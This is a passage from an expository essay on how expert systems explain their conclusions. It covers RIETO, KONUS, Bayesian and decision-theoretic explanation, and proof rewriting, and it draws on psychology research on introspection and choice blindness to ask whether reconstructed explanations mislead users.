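RIETO shows all three groups and leaves the decision to the user. This is much more useful than the answer to "why 500?", which might have been only R1. The user can now see that R1 gives no reason to prefer 500 to 750, and he also learns about the lot size. He has to decide whether the limit for cast iron matters more than the time saved.

When no rule supports the alternative, RIETO shows the most specific rules that support the original. When no rule supports the original, it shows the most specific rules that support the alternative and reports that the user's value is better.

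One gap in the procedure is that its set operations treat strict rules and recommendations alike. If R2 were strict and R4 only a recommendation, R2 would rule out 750, but the sets would still show one rule for 750 and one against it.

The three groups also leave out any rule that both values break. Suppose a rule R5 required a speed between 610 and 690 on this machine. It would apply to the case and belong to KQP, but it would be in neither KQPS nor KQPA, so the user would compare 500 with 750 without learning that both break a rule. If R5 were the only applicable rule, both sets would be empty, and the procedure, taken literally, would present 750 as better without giving any argument for it.

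A related program from the following year does report the rules that both options break. *Conserving Corporate Knowledge for Crankshaft Design* (Kühn and Höfling, 1994) describes KONUS, a prototype that stored one engineer's knowledge of crankshafts so that his colleagues could consult it. The company often received requests to make a design cheaper, so a typical question was why the engine could not use a cheaper bearing. KONUS counts the applicable rules that support both bearings, only the original, only the alternative, or neither. It also counts the rules that don't currently apply but would support the alternative if they did. From these, the user can work out what else must change to make the cheaper bearing acceptable.

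### When no rule supports the plan

A trace-based explainer can always show something, because a program must take some steps to reach an answer. RIETO, however, can fail to find an explanation in two ways.

If no rule both mentions the attribute and applies to the case, the program reports that it cannot explain the planned value. This happens when the knowledge base has a gap, and the value may still be good.

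If rules apply but the plan breaks all of them, RIETO reports that it cannot justify the value and lists the rules that call for a different one. If the lot in the illustration were small, R4 would not apply. A plan with a speed of 850 would then break R1 and R2, which set limits of 800 and 600, and RIETO would show the user both rules. This amounts to a criticism of the plan, and Kühn and Birk compare RIETO in this respect to critiquing systems, which monitor a designer's work in progress and point out errors.

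The bias in the third criterion is therefore limited. RIETO favours the plan when at least one rule supports it and opposes the plan when none does, so a single weak recommendation can decide which. For example, with a large lot, R4 would support a speed of 850, and the answer to "why 850?" would cite the lot size without mentioning that the speed was 250 over the limit in R2.

Kühn and Höfling made such a conflict harder to miss in KONUS. When someone asks why a design has a certain feature, KONUS searches for applicable rules for and against the feature and reports how many support the design. Kühn and Höfling add that a system like this can offer a plausible explanation even if its knowledge is partly contradictory or too incomplete to produce the design. KONUS needed that ability because the crankshafts it explained were the company's earlier designs, and no program had recorded how the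 engineers arrived at them.

### Questions about the rules

Once RIETO has shown a rule, the user can ask why he should believe it. The answer has a different logical form because a rule is a general statement, which particular facts cannot prove. The set of facts A therefore has to be empty, and other general rules would have to entail the rule. Kühn and Birk found that such rules were usually missing, because they had stored the knowledge much as textbooks and experts expressed it, and textbooks and experts rarely derive one recommendation from another.

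At this point RIETO stops deducing and follows the rule's reason link to a piece of stored text. For the rule about rough cuts in cast iron, the text is "otherwise high tool wear". If a rule has no reason link, RIETO cannot explain it. Kühn and Birk expected this to be tolerable, because textbooks for practitioners tend to give reasons where practitioners need them. RIETO also stores the reason only as text, so it can check that a speed is below 800 but not whether a higher speed would wear out the tool.

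A user asks a Source question to find out where a rule came from. For a rule from a document, RIETO gives the bibliographic reference. In the sample session, the user learns that rule rcm11 comes from a basic textbook on lathe work. For a rule from an expert, RIETO gives the expert's name and the occasion, such as an interview about cutting parameters for iron. Kühn and Birk included this because professionals often settle arguments by naming their authorities. Naming a source supports a rule differently from giving a reason, since a machinist may trust the textbook without knowing why the rule holds.

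An Info question asks about an attribute of the plan, and the answer lists every rule that passes the first two criteria. For the speed in the illustration, the list would be R1, R2 and R4. A user who had asked only "why 500?" would find the argument from the lot size in this list, without first having to think of an alternative speed. Kühn and Birk also hoped that users would judge the system by the length of the list. If RIETO had only one rule about cutting speed, users would have good reason to doubt its advice about it.

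### Why there is no How

RIETO's control panel has buttons for Why, Why not, Source and Info, but none for MYCIN's other command, HOW. Kühn and Birk explain in a footnote that RIETO does not support How questions because it follows a purely reconstructive approach.

To show that R1 applies, RIETO has to prove that the material is cast iron, and the user can ask Why about that derived fact as well. Even without a trace of the planner's reasoning, RIETO could have printed this proof under the heading "How" and let users assume that the planner had reasoned the same way. The proof would be correct metallurgy, but the planner might have looked the material up in a table or never classified it at all.

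Leaving out the button doesn't remove all the ambiguity, because a user who asks "why is the speed 500?" may still mistake the answer for the planner's own reasons. Kühn and Birk saw that someone might call this deception and offered a defence. Their interface at least never presents its answers as showing how the planner chose the speed.

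## Which other programs explained results in terms they had not computed with?

MYCIN's trace was hard to follow partly because the reasons behind its rules were missing. Some other expert systems reached their advice by multiplying probabilities, and some theorem provers found proofs by a method that mathematicians don't use. These programs could print a complete and correct record of their steps, but it still meant very little to most readers. More knowledge would not have made the record easier to read, so researchers looked for other terms in which to explain the results.

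Lacave and Díez, in *A review of explanation methods for Bayesian networks*, contrast probabilistic systems with rule-based programs, which tried to imitate how experts reason. Probabilistic systems follow a normative method, which sets out how anyone ought to revise a belief when new evidence arrives. Lacave and Díez conclude that this made them more accurate and robust, but also harder to explain, because the method is more foreign to people.

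### One sneeze in numbers

In *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, a 1990 paper that later went online, Henrion and Druzdzel (2013) use an example small enough to work by hand. Harry is visiting a new acquaintance and starts to sneeze. He may be getting a cold, or a cat in the house may have set off an allergy.

Before the sneeze, the probability that Harry has a cold is 0.08 and the probability that a cat is present is 0.1. A cat causes an allergy attack with probability 0.8, and nothing else causes one. A cold and an allergy attack each cause sneezing with probability 0.9, and nothing else in the example does. If Harry has both, the two act independently, so the probability that he sneezes is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99.

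To update the probability of a cold, one can list every combination, multiply its probability by the chance that it would make Harry sneeze, and divide each product by the total.

| Combination | Before the sneeze | Chance of sneezing | Product | After the sneeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, no cat | 0.0720 | 0.90 | 0.06480 | 0.467 |
| Cold, cat, no allergy | 0.0016 | 0.90 | 0.00144 | 0.010 |
| Cold, cat, allergy | 0.0064 | 0.99 | 0.00634 | 0.046 |
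| No cold, cat, allergy | 0.0736 | 0.90 | 0.06624 | 0.477 |
| No cold, no allergy | 0.8464 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sneeze has raised the probability of a cold from 0.08 to 0.52, the sum of the first three rows, which contain a cold.

One way to explain this result stays close to the arithmetic. *Answer justification in medical decision support systems based on Bayesian classification* (Reggia and Perricone, 1985) addressed the problem for medical programs, several of which explained the importance of a finding by its likelihood ratio. This is how many times more probable the finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Harry's sneeze has a probability of 0.907 if he has a cold and 0.072 if he doesn't, so the ratio is 12.6. Multiplying the original odds of a cold (0.08 to 0.92) by 12.6 gives the new odds. The logarithm of the ratio is the *weight of evidence*, and a program can add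 up the weights for and against a diagnosis.

In *Answer Justification in Diagnostic Expert Systems*, Reggia, Perricone and colleagues (1985) separate two questions a doctor may ask about a list of possible diagnoses: why a disorder is on the list, and why it ranks where it does. The programs in that paper were abductive, meaning they looked for disorders that would account for the findings. A ledger of weights explains the ranking.

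The ledger works only if the findings are independent of each other once we know whether the hypothesis is true, and in Harry's case they are not. Suppose he notices small paw prints on the furniture after the sneeze. Paw prints on their own have no bearing on colds, so a ledger with fixed weights would give them zero weight and leave the probability of a cold unchanged. But the prints suggest a cat, which would explain the sneezing, so with Henrion and Druzdzel's figures the probability of a cold falls from 0.52 to about 0.27.

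### The same sneeze as two stories

Henrion and Druzdzel asked people to think aloud about problems like Harry's. Their subjects rarely used numbers, and they often compared a few complete stories that would account for the evidence. The researchers built a prototype, QIQ, to explain a probability in the same way. Each story, or *scenario*, gives every relevant variable a value and puts causes before their effects.

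For the sneeze, QIQ first states that a cold or an allergy must have caused it. The most likely story with a cold has no cat and hence no allergy, and its probability is 0.47. The most likely story without a cold has a cat causing an allergy, with probability 0.48. QIQ puts the other stories with a cold into an unnamed remainder with probability 0.06. It then explains that the two main stories are about equally likely because a cold is much less likely than no cold (0.08 against 0.92), but no cat is much more likely than a cat (0.9 against 0.1). It concludes that a cold is "slightly more likely than not".

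The two leading stories don't support that conclusion, because the one without a cold is slightly more probable. If they were the only possibilities, the probability of a cold would be just under a half. The unnamed stories raise it above a half, mostly through the case in which Harry has both a cold and an allergy. QIQ leaves minor stories unnamed when together they make up less than 15 per cent of their own list, regardless of how close the two lists are to each other.

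The comparison between the stories also omits a factor, the 0.8 chance that a cat sets off the allergy. Multiplying the two contrasts gives 0.78, which would make the cold story about a fifth less likely than its rival, but including the missing factor brings the ratio to 0.98. By the stated rule, QIQ's explanations include by default any contrast greater than a factor of 1.2, so this one, at 1.25, should have appeared.

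Henrion and Druzdzel also describe an explanation that traces only the direction of each effect. Suppose Harry, after the sneeze and the paw prints, hears a dog bark in the next room. The bark is evidence of a dog. The dog helps explain the paw prints, which weakens the evidence for a cat. Without a cat, an allergy is less likely, so a cold becomes more likely again as the cause of the sneeze.

Two of these steps depend on *explaining away*, in which evidence for one cause of an observed effect lowers belief in another. Henrion and Druzdzel prove when this happens. If A and B are independent causes and someone has observed their effect C, then learning that A is true lowers the probability of B exactly when

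P(C | A and B) × P(C | neither) < P(C | A only) × P(C | B only).

For the cold and the allergy, the left side is 0.99 × 0 = 0 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the condition holds. The theorem guarantees the direction of the step, and most verbal explanations have no such guarantee. As described, the method handles only yes-or-no variables in networks with a single path between any two variables.

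The bark raises the probability of a cold from about 0.27 to 0.44, but the trace reports only an increase, so a reader can't tell whether a cold is now more likely than not. QIQ's scenario account gives the figure, but it also describes 0.44 as "fairly unlikely", which a reader who ignored the number might take to mean a probability well below that.

### What the stories have to do with the computation

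Considering every possible scenario, as in the table above, is exact Bayesian inference. But each additional yes-or-no variable doubles the number of scenarios, so programs that handle large networks usually pass local updates from variable to variable, or simplify the network step by step, instead of listing every scenario. Lacave and Díez observe that scenario explanations aim to make the reasoning understandable even though the program itself does not use scenarios to update.

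QIQ's account would be false as a decision explanation if someone took it for a report of such a program's steps. It is approximately right about what the network implies, and the size of the remainder shows roughly how close it is. The answer and the stories both come from the network, whereas Rex has no such common source because its textbook knowledge is separate.

Suermondt's program INSITE, which Lacave and Díez also review, ignored the method of updating in a different way. It judged how much a finding mattered by measuring how much the conclusion changed when that finding was left out. It then looked for the paths through the network that connected the important findings to the conclusion, and shaded the paths that counted against the result. Testing findings this way would have kept the unused white crust out of the explanation of the damp wall in the second section. The computation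 needed to search for paths grew exponentially with the size of the network.

### Advice with the numbers taken out

A program that recommends an action needs values as well as probabilities. In decision theory, each possible outcome has a *utility*, a number that measures how good it is. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. A decision tree shows the actions and outcomes as branches.

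Langlotz, Shortliffe and Fagan (1988), in *A Methodology for Generating Computer-based Explanations of Decision-theoretic Advice*, wanted doctors to be able to use decision-theoretic advice without following the mathematics. They noted that human decision analysts already gave useful, intuitive explanations of decision trees. Their program looked for differences between the branches that accounted for the difference in expected utility. It then chose an explanation technique and applied it to the most important differences to produce a symbolic argument, which it turned into English without formulas, probabilities or utilities.

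The following case is an invented illustration with made-up figures. A doctor can prescribe a drug or recommend surgery.

| | Cured | Not cured | Dies in surgery | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.70 × 100 | 0.30 × 40 | | 82.0 |
| Surgery | 0.85 × 95 | 0.13 × 35 | 0.02 × 0 | 85.3 |

The options differ in the shape of the tree, since only surgery has a branch for death, and in the figures, since surgery has the higher chance of a cure. A program of this type might write that surgery is the better choice because its higher chance of curing the patient outweighs the risk of dying in the operation.

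Every part of that explanation comes from the calculation, but it doesn't show how narrowly surgery won. If the risk of death were 6 per cent and the chance of a cure 81 per cent, surgery would score 81.5 and the drug would win. The drug would also win if the patient disliked surgery enough to rate a surgical cure at 90 instead of 95. A doctor who knows that his hospital has a poor surgical record, or that this patient dreads operations, can't tell from the text that either fact would reverse the advice.

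Langlotz and his co-authors suggested that clinicians might find such explanations more persuasive and acceptable than those from decision analysis or symbolic processing alone. They may well be right, but the doctor has to take the word "outweighs" on trust, because it is the one part of the argument he has no figures to check.

### Proofs that no mathematician would write

Automated theorem provers often use *resolution*. The program assumes the theorem is false, rewrites everything as "either/or" statements, and combines pairs of them, cancelling opposite parts, until it reaches a contradiction. A simple example is the theorem that if A is a subset of B, and B is a subset of C, then A is a subset of C. In the table, k is the program's name for a member of A that is not in C, which must exist if the theorem is false.

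| Line | Statement | Comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A is not a subset of C | Assumption that the theorem is false |
| 2 | k is in A | Line 1 and the definition of subset |
| 3 | k is not in C | Line 1 and the definition of subset |
| 4 | Anything is either outside A or in B | "A is a subset of B" and the definition |
| 5 | k is in B | Lines 2 and 4 |
| 6 | Anything is either outside B or in C | "B is a subset of C" and the definition |
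| 7 | k is in C | Lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | Contradiction | Lines 3 and 7 |

A prover would print these lines in symbols, and a harder theorem might need hundreds of them. A mathematician would write something more like this:

> Take any member of A. It is in B, because A is a subset of B. It is therefore in C, because B is a subset of C. So A is a subset of C.

Programs could already convert resolution proofs into *natural deduction*, a formal system whose individual rules resemble ordinary argument. Each step was easy to follow, but there were far too many of them. To get from "x is in A" to "x is in B", such a proof has separate steps for stating the definition of subset, applying it to A and B, taking the half of the definition that is needed, applying that half to x, and drawing the conclusion.

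In the 1990s, the computer scientist Xiaorong Huang developed a procedure that replaced each of these runs of small steps with a single step, justified by the definition, axiom or theorem behind it. He called these definitions, axioms and theorems assertions, and the result a proof at the *assertion level*. In the example, "because A is a subset of B" is one step at that level.

Armin Fiedler's P.rex, a proof explainer from 2001 unrelated to Wick and Thompson's Rex, kept a model of what the reader knew and adapted its presentation of the proof to it. A reader could interrupt to object that a step was too difficult, and P.rex would explain that step in smaller ones. Lacave and Díez place Fiedler's work among the most sophisticated methods of explanation, in which the system holds a dialogue with its user.

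Neither program needed to report the prover's search, which may have included many statements that led nowhere. An engineer needs that record to make the prover faster, but a mathematician can verify the theorem without it by checking that each step of the rewritten proof follows from earlier ones. If every step does, the theorem holds, even if the prover contained a bug or the rewriting program changed the argument completely.

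A diagnostic argument can look sound but be wrong because it omits evidence. A valid proof doesn't have this problem, since adding a true statement can't undo its conclusion. In Harry's case, considering the paw prints along with his sneeze cuts the probability of a cold almost in half.

The reader of a rewritten proof must still accept the axioms and be able to follow each step at the level of detail given. He can easily check a step justified "by the definition of subset", but when a step cites a difficult theorem, he may have to trust it or ask for more detail. P.rex's smaller steps were therefore useful for checking as well as for teaching.

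### Keeping some of the original structure

Two other designs gave the explanation its own material but restricted what it could include. In the 1998 design by Barzilay and colleagues, the expert system filled in a description for communication as it ran. They distinguished what a program must know to reason in a field from what it must know to talk about it, and separated both from the field's conventions of communication. In the damp wall example, the knowledge for reasoning would include Rule 23 and its five points. The knowledge for talking about the field would include the flowerbed, the waterproof layer and the relation between them, which a surveyor would mention. The white crust would probably have been left out here too, since no rule would have added it to the description.

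In *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*, Fennel and Johannes proposed an explanation system with the same layers as the expert system: data, objects, rules about the subject, and rules of strategy. Its upper layers could contain more than the expert system's, including short tutorials that the expert system did not need to solve problems. Fennel and Johannes also advocated writing rules in the form "if, then, because". They thought builders should collect the reasons in their first interviews with experts, which tended to yield better explanations than problem-solving rules. They did not require the explanation system to be able to solve the original problem, as they understood Wick and Thompson to do.

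They accepted that an explanation could use an artificially constructed tree to show how the system had reached a decision. The tree did not have to reflect all the reasoning, but it should give "at least a 'feeling'" for the structure of the problem and the kind of search the system had used.

Even this loose requirement would exclude some readable explanations. The damp wall program scored three hypotheses side by side. A tree that showed the gutter being ruled out first, then the failed damp-proof course, leaving the flowerbed, would be easy to follow, but the program did not reason by elimination. A tree with three branches and the evidence for and against each one would meet the requirement, even without the scores. It would also show the homeowner the rival diagnosis that his original explanation left out. Fennel and Johannes give no test for whether a tree conveys the right feeling,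 so the system's builder would have to judge each case.

### Closeness and checking

The table arranges these explanations by coupling, with the closest first. The order is a judgement, particularly in the middle.

| Explanation | What it keeps of the reasoning | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of evidence | The arithmetic, on a different scale | The total, if the findings are independent |
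| Decision tree in words | The tree and the direction of each difference | The directions, but not the balance between them |
| Communication layer | What the system recorded for the purpose during the run | Whether the recorded facts fit the case |
| Rewritten proof | The logical content of the proof, without the search | Every step, given the axioms |
| Artificial tree | The outline of the problem and the strategy | Individual rules and their reasons, if the builder supplied them |
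| Scenarios | The network and its answer, without the updating | The sum of the stories, given the network's probabilities |

Closer coupling to the system's reasoning does not make an explanation easier to check. The decision tree in words comes directly from the calculation, but a doctor can't confirm its verdict. The scenario account leaves out the steps of the updating, but a reader with the network's probabilities can redo the sum and find that the unnamed 0.06 determines the result. RIETO has no access to the planner's reasoning and would rank below all of these in coupling, though a machinist can still check a planned speed against the limit in a rule.

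Where Rex belongs would depend on its filter. If the filter let through few clues, Rex would be close to RIETO. However, its reader could check the separate causal links but not whether they led to the right diagnosis.

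## Do human experts explain by reconstructing?

Wick also argued that an explanation could depart from the program's reasoning because human experts do the same. After solving a problem, an expert forgets many details of how he did it. If someone asks, he combines what he remembers with other knowledge, such as textbook material. Wick thought this freedom might partly account for the high quality of human explanations, and he wanted to give expert systems the same freedom.

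He cites a 1984 book by the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon for the claim about memory, but nothing for the suggestion that reconstruction makes explanations better. Experts might explain well for other reasons, such as being able to see when a listener is lost.

Wick and colleagues also examined the question in a protocol study of integral calculus. A protocol is a record of what someone says about a task, so researchers can compare a protocol of solving a problem with one of explaining it. In an invented example, a mathematician integrating 2x cos(x²) sees at a glance that the answer is sin(x²), because he has met many similar integrals. To explain it to a student, he substitutes u for x², replaces 2x dx with du, and integrates cos u. He didn't make that substitution when he solved the problem, but it is correct, and the student can check the answer by differentiating it.

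Comparing the two protocols would reveal the extra step, but not whether the mathematician knew he had added it or believed he had solved the problem that way.

### Remembering and inferring

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) set out a model of what people can report about their own thinking. People can remember only information they attended to. It stays briefly in short-term memory, which holds perhaps four familiar items, and some of it passes into long-term memory, where they may or may not find it later. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in his head can report intermediate results such as 315 (7 times 45) because he attends to them, but he has no steps to report when he adds 3 and 4, because he just retrieves the 7.

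With practice, more tasks become automatic, like adding 3 and 4. Ericsson and Simon compare this to running a compiled program, which is faster but doesn't make its intermediate results available. MYCIN's tetracycline rule was compiled in a similar sense, since it went straight from the child's age to the prohibition. Experts have had the most practice, so they may have the least to report about routine cases. Ericsson and Simon mention that chess grandmasters often left out the information that had led them directly to a move.

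A person who is asked about something he never attended to has to infer the answer. He might do the task again and watch himself, or generalize from the few occasions he remembers. He might also rely on general knowledge of how one *ought* to do such a task, which is close to Wick's textbook material. Ericsson and Simon warn that a report based on such general knowledge may have little to do with what the person actually did. They agree with Wick about the gaps in memory, but they treat what fills them as a source of error.

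The wording of a question can also encourage inference. If an experimenter asks "Did you use X as a subgoal?", a person can say yes without consulting his memory. An unprompted remark that he was first trying to get X is better evidence.

### Plausible reasons for the wrong causes

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. In their view, people who explain a choice usually pick a cause that seems plausible, though this feels to them like introspection.

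One of their main examples is an experiment Norman Maier published in 1931. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked around the room, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even when he pressed them. One, a psychology professor, said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees.

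Maier showed some people a second hint, a weight twirling on a cord, which he had found to be useless. Everyone who saw it before the real hint said that it had helped and the real one had not. The useless hint looks more like a cause of the solution because it involves a weight on a cord.

In one of several small studies of their own, Nisbett and Wilson had 81 students memorize word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later name, among other things, a detergent. Memorizing the pairs raised the frequency of the target answers, such as Tide, from 10 to 20 per cent on average. Students almost never gave the word pairs as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

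Some of those students were probably right, because if the pairs raised the rate from 10 to 20 per cent, about half of the students who gave a target answer would have given it anyway. The study shows that the group as a whole overlooked an influence, but not which students were wrong about themselves.

In another study, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings, said which was the best quality and explained why. The pairs were identical, so any reason that credited the chosen pair with better quality had to be mistaken. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but no one mentioned position, and almost everyone denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson concede that some people might have denied it to avoid looking foolish.

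They also describe an experiment by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows that compared people's reports of what influenced their judgements with outsiders' guesses. Women read a job application from a would-be counsellor at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied five factors: whether the file described her as attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee at the interview, whether she had been in a car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and reported how each factor had affected each judgement. Other people, who never saw the file, predicted the effects from a short description of each factor.

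| Judgement | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' predictions | Correlation of readers' reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

A correlation of 1 means that two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they show no such pattern. The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where people commonly expect academic credentials to matter, and the outsiders were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same common theories about what affects a judgement. They proposed counting a correct report as evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

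These figures are less precise than they look, because each correlation compares only five pairs of averages, one for each factor. No reader saw the applicant both with and without the spilled coffee, so the experiment measured the coffee's effect on groups rather than on individual readers. Ericsson and Simon point out that people can't answer a question about a difference between groups from memory, because they never compared themselves with a group that saw a different file.

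### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had *not* chosen, then asked the participant to explain the choice.

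Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13 per cent) at the time. The figure was at most 26 per cent when it included switches they claimed afterwards to have noticed. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall and colleagues (2010) similarly found that people detected no more than a third of switches involving the taste of jam and the smell of tea.

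Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the reasons people gave after a switch and the reasons they gave for their real choices. Some of the reasons given after a switch could not have been true, as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman said they chose her for her dark hair. Others must have come from the original choice, as when someone looking at a photograph of a solemn face said they liked the woman's smile. Many were general enough to fit either face. Wick describes a similar mixture of real memory and material from elsewhere.

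The British Psychological Society reports that, according to Johansson, interviews afterwards confirmed that the effect was real and that participants had not just noticed the switch and been too polite to say so. If so, their explanations were sincere *post-hoc rationalizations*, in which someone composes reasons after a decision and presents them as if they had led to the decision.

The experiment by Johansson and colleagues shows that a confident and detailed explanation may be false. They also mention a more radical reading, on which false reasons are the norm and a truthful report is what needs proof. Their experiment doesn't establish that, because the participants had the wrong photograph in front of them and were asked a question that assumed they had chosen it. People can invent reasons in that situation without usually doing so for choices they really made.

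### When self-reports are accurate

Ericsson and Simon thought their own model would predict the failures in Nisbett and Wilson's review. Many of the questions invited people to theorize. In one study, an experimenter told participants that they had taken more electric shock than average and asked, "Why do you suppose you did?" Other questions were about imaginary situations or asked for a summary of many trials.

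The two pairs also disagree about timing. Nisbett and Wilson write that almost all the studies questioned people immediately, often within seconds. Ericsson and Simon reply that the delay was usually long enough for the relevant information to have left short-term memory. Both could be right, because a few seconds of other mental activity can clear information from short-term memory.

Ericsson and Simon also read Maier's results differently. The people who failed to mention his hint described the solution as coming to them in a single step, while everyone who described more than one step reported the hint. On this reading, people who worked the solution out gradually remembered the hint, and the others had no intermediate steps to remember. This doesn't explain why people credited the useless hint, a result Ericsson and Simon do not discuss.

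Ericsson and Simon recommend asking people to think aloud as they work, or asking them immediately afterwards what they remember of a particular case. They cite a study in which people stated a rule before sorting each card, then put the card where they had said they would in all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But stating a rule and then following it is much easier to report than recognizing a disease from long experience. Ericsson and Simon also hold that an incomplete report can still be reliable about what it includes.

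Nisbett and Wilson accept that people are often right about their reasons. They expect accurate reports when the real cause is easy to notice and plausible, and there are few other plausible causes. For example, someone who dislikes a stranger for hitting him will give the correct reason.

Nisbett and Wilson also discuss trained professionals, who matter most for Wick's argument. In studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, researchers compared how much importance these experts said they gave each piece of information with how much it had in their actual judgements. The researchers found serious discrepancies, but also some agreement in almost all the studies. Nisbett and Wilson suggest that the experts were remembering the rules they had learned in training. For the same reason, they expect a car mechanic to be reasonably accurate about how he decides between an ignition fault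 and a carburettor fault.

To test this, they propose asking a stockbroker how his neighbour weighs the same information. If that answer predicts the stockbroker's own decisions as well as his account of himself does, his account is no evidence that he can observe his own reasoning.

Other critics have rejected this way of testing self-knowledge. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls Nisbett and Wilson's review selective, and argues that the test is confounded because it treats similarity between participants' and outsiders' answers as evidence. In the intelligence judgement, for example, a reader who really remembered being impressed by the credentials would give the same answer as an outsider who guessed it, so their agreement can't show whether the reader remembered or guessed. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* considers whether people could train themselves to introspect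 better, but still requires evidence that any improvement in accuracy comes from better access rather than better guessing.

According to *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, different parts of psychology still give very different answers about how much people know about their own choices.

### From experts to programs

This research supports Wick's claim that people reconstruct their reasoning when they explain it. Most of the evidence that they sincerely give wrong reasons comes from students and shoppers making small choices, not from experts explaining a diagnosis. But Ericsson and Simon's model gives a good reason to expect gaps in an expert's memory too. None of these experiments tested whether reconstructed reasons helped a listener understand, so they neither support nor weaken Wick's suggestion about the quality of such explanations.

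The analogy with programs has a more basic weakness, because an expert reconstructs reasoning he has partly forgotten, while an expert system can keep a complete trace. The case for ignoring that trace therefore has to rest on the reader's needs, not on the limits of human memory. The analogy is closer for KONUS, which explained old crankshaft designs, because no one had recorded the engineers' reasoning.

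Textbook knowledge is also a better guide to an expert's reasoning than to a program's. A clinician who learned from a textbook that a high score on a certain scale indicates severe illness probably uses that score. If he fills a gap in his memory of his reasoning with what he was taught, he has a fair chance of being right. Rex's textbook knowledge was separate from the expert system's rules, and nothing required the two to match.

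When the two don't match, a program that looks for plausible connections can make the same mistake as Maier's participants. It would have a good causal story about how the twirling weight helped and might never consider the swinging cord. The white crust got into the explanation of the damp wall this way, even though no rule had used it.

Kampik and Gabbay, in *Explainable Reasoning in Face of Contradictions*, also draw lessons for machine design from human reasoning, but they don't recommend copying people here. They cite research suggesting that people tend to decide by intuition and then reason backwards to an explanation if they need one. Their example is the football coach José Mourinho, who said while at Chelsea that he loved the fans too much ever to join Tottenham. When he later did, a journalist asked what had changed, and he replied that he had said it before Chelsea sacked him.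 The reply makes the two statements consistent, but he and the journalists laughed at it.

Kampik and Gabbay place this backward reasoning at the third of four levels of intelligent reasoning. At the fourth, an agent starts with an explainable model that governs its decisions, and revises the model when experience shows that a change would help.

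## Does a reconstructed explanation mislead the person who reads it?

The people who missed Maier's hint gave sincere but mistaken accounts of how they had found the pendulum. A program that reconstructs its reasoning could leave its user with a similar false belief. Kühn and Birk raised this objection against their own tool, RIETO. One might argue that it deceives the user when it explains a plan with knowledge the planner did not use. They question the value of a convincing explanation if nothing guarantees that the planner applied the displayed knowledge to this job or will apply it to similar jobs.

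Suppose a machinist asks why the cutting speed for a cast-iron part is 500 metres per minute, and RIETO shows him the rule that cast iron needs a speed below 600. The planner actually copied the 500 from the last plan in its files without checking the material. The machinist now wrongly believes that the planner used the rule to choose the speed, and he may expect it to take the material into account next time. If the next part is alloyed steel, with a limit of 400, the planner may well propose 500 again.

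### Keeping the reasons with the code

Some designers ruled out answers of this kind. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, list nine requirements and put *fidelity*, also called *faithfulness*, first. They credit William Swartout with the principle that an explanation must accurately reflect the system's knowledge and reasoning if people are to trust it.

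To guarantee fidelity, Moore and Paris want the explanation facility to compose its text directly from the knowledge the system uses to solve problems. They reject text a programmer wrote in advance, because the system keeps changing and nobody can make sure the old text still describes it.

RIETO meets only part of this requirement. It shares a knowledge base with the planner, but the planner does not use every rule for every plan, so sharing the knowledge base doesn't make an explanation faithful to the planner's reasoning. RIETO also tests the plan against a formal rule and then prints a stored sentence linked to that rule. If an engineer lowered the formal limit from 800 to 700 and forgot to update the sentence, RIETO would check the plan against 700 but show the machinist a limit of 800.

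Swartout's own solution was to record the reasons for a program while it was being written. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, points out that a cook can follow a recipe and bake a cake without knowing what the baking powder is for. An expert system can likewise perform well without any record of the reasons behind its rules, which its designers worked out in their heads. XPLAIN therefore uses an automatic programmer, which writes the expert system and records how it got from general goals to specific instructions.

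Swartout tried this on a program that advises doctors on digitalis, a heart drug whose helpful dose is close to its poisonous one. The automatic programmer draws on a *domain model*, which contains facts, and *domain principles*, which contain methods. One fact is that digitalis makes it more likely that other parts of the heart will take over from its natural pacemaker. Low potassium in the blood does the same, and several pacemakers at once can cause a dangerous rhythm. One method is to look for conditions that make a patient more sensitive to a drug and reduce the dose if the patient has any of them. The automatic programmer applies this principle to the fact about potassium to produce a check of the patient's potassium level, and it records both the principle and the fact.

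When the finished program runs, it only compares a potassium reading with a threshold and adjusts the dose, so a trace of the run would contain nothing about pacemakers. But XPLAIN can use the record to show the doctor why low potassium calls for less digitalis, and this reason did produce the check. If someone deleted the fact about potassium from the domain model and had XPLAIN write the program again, both the check and its justification would disappear. Deleting the same fact from Rex's textbook knowledge would change the explanation but not the dose.

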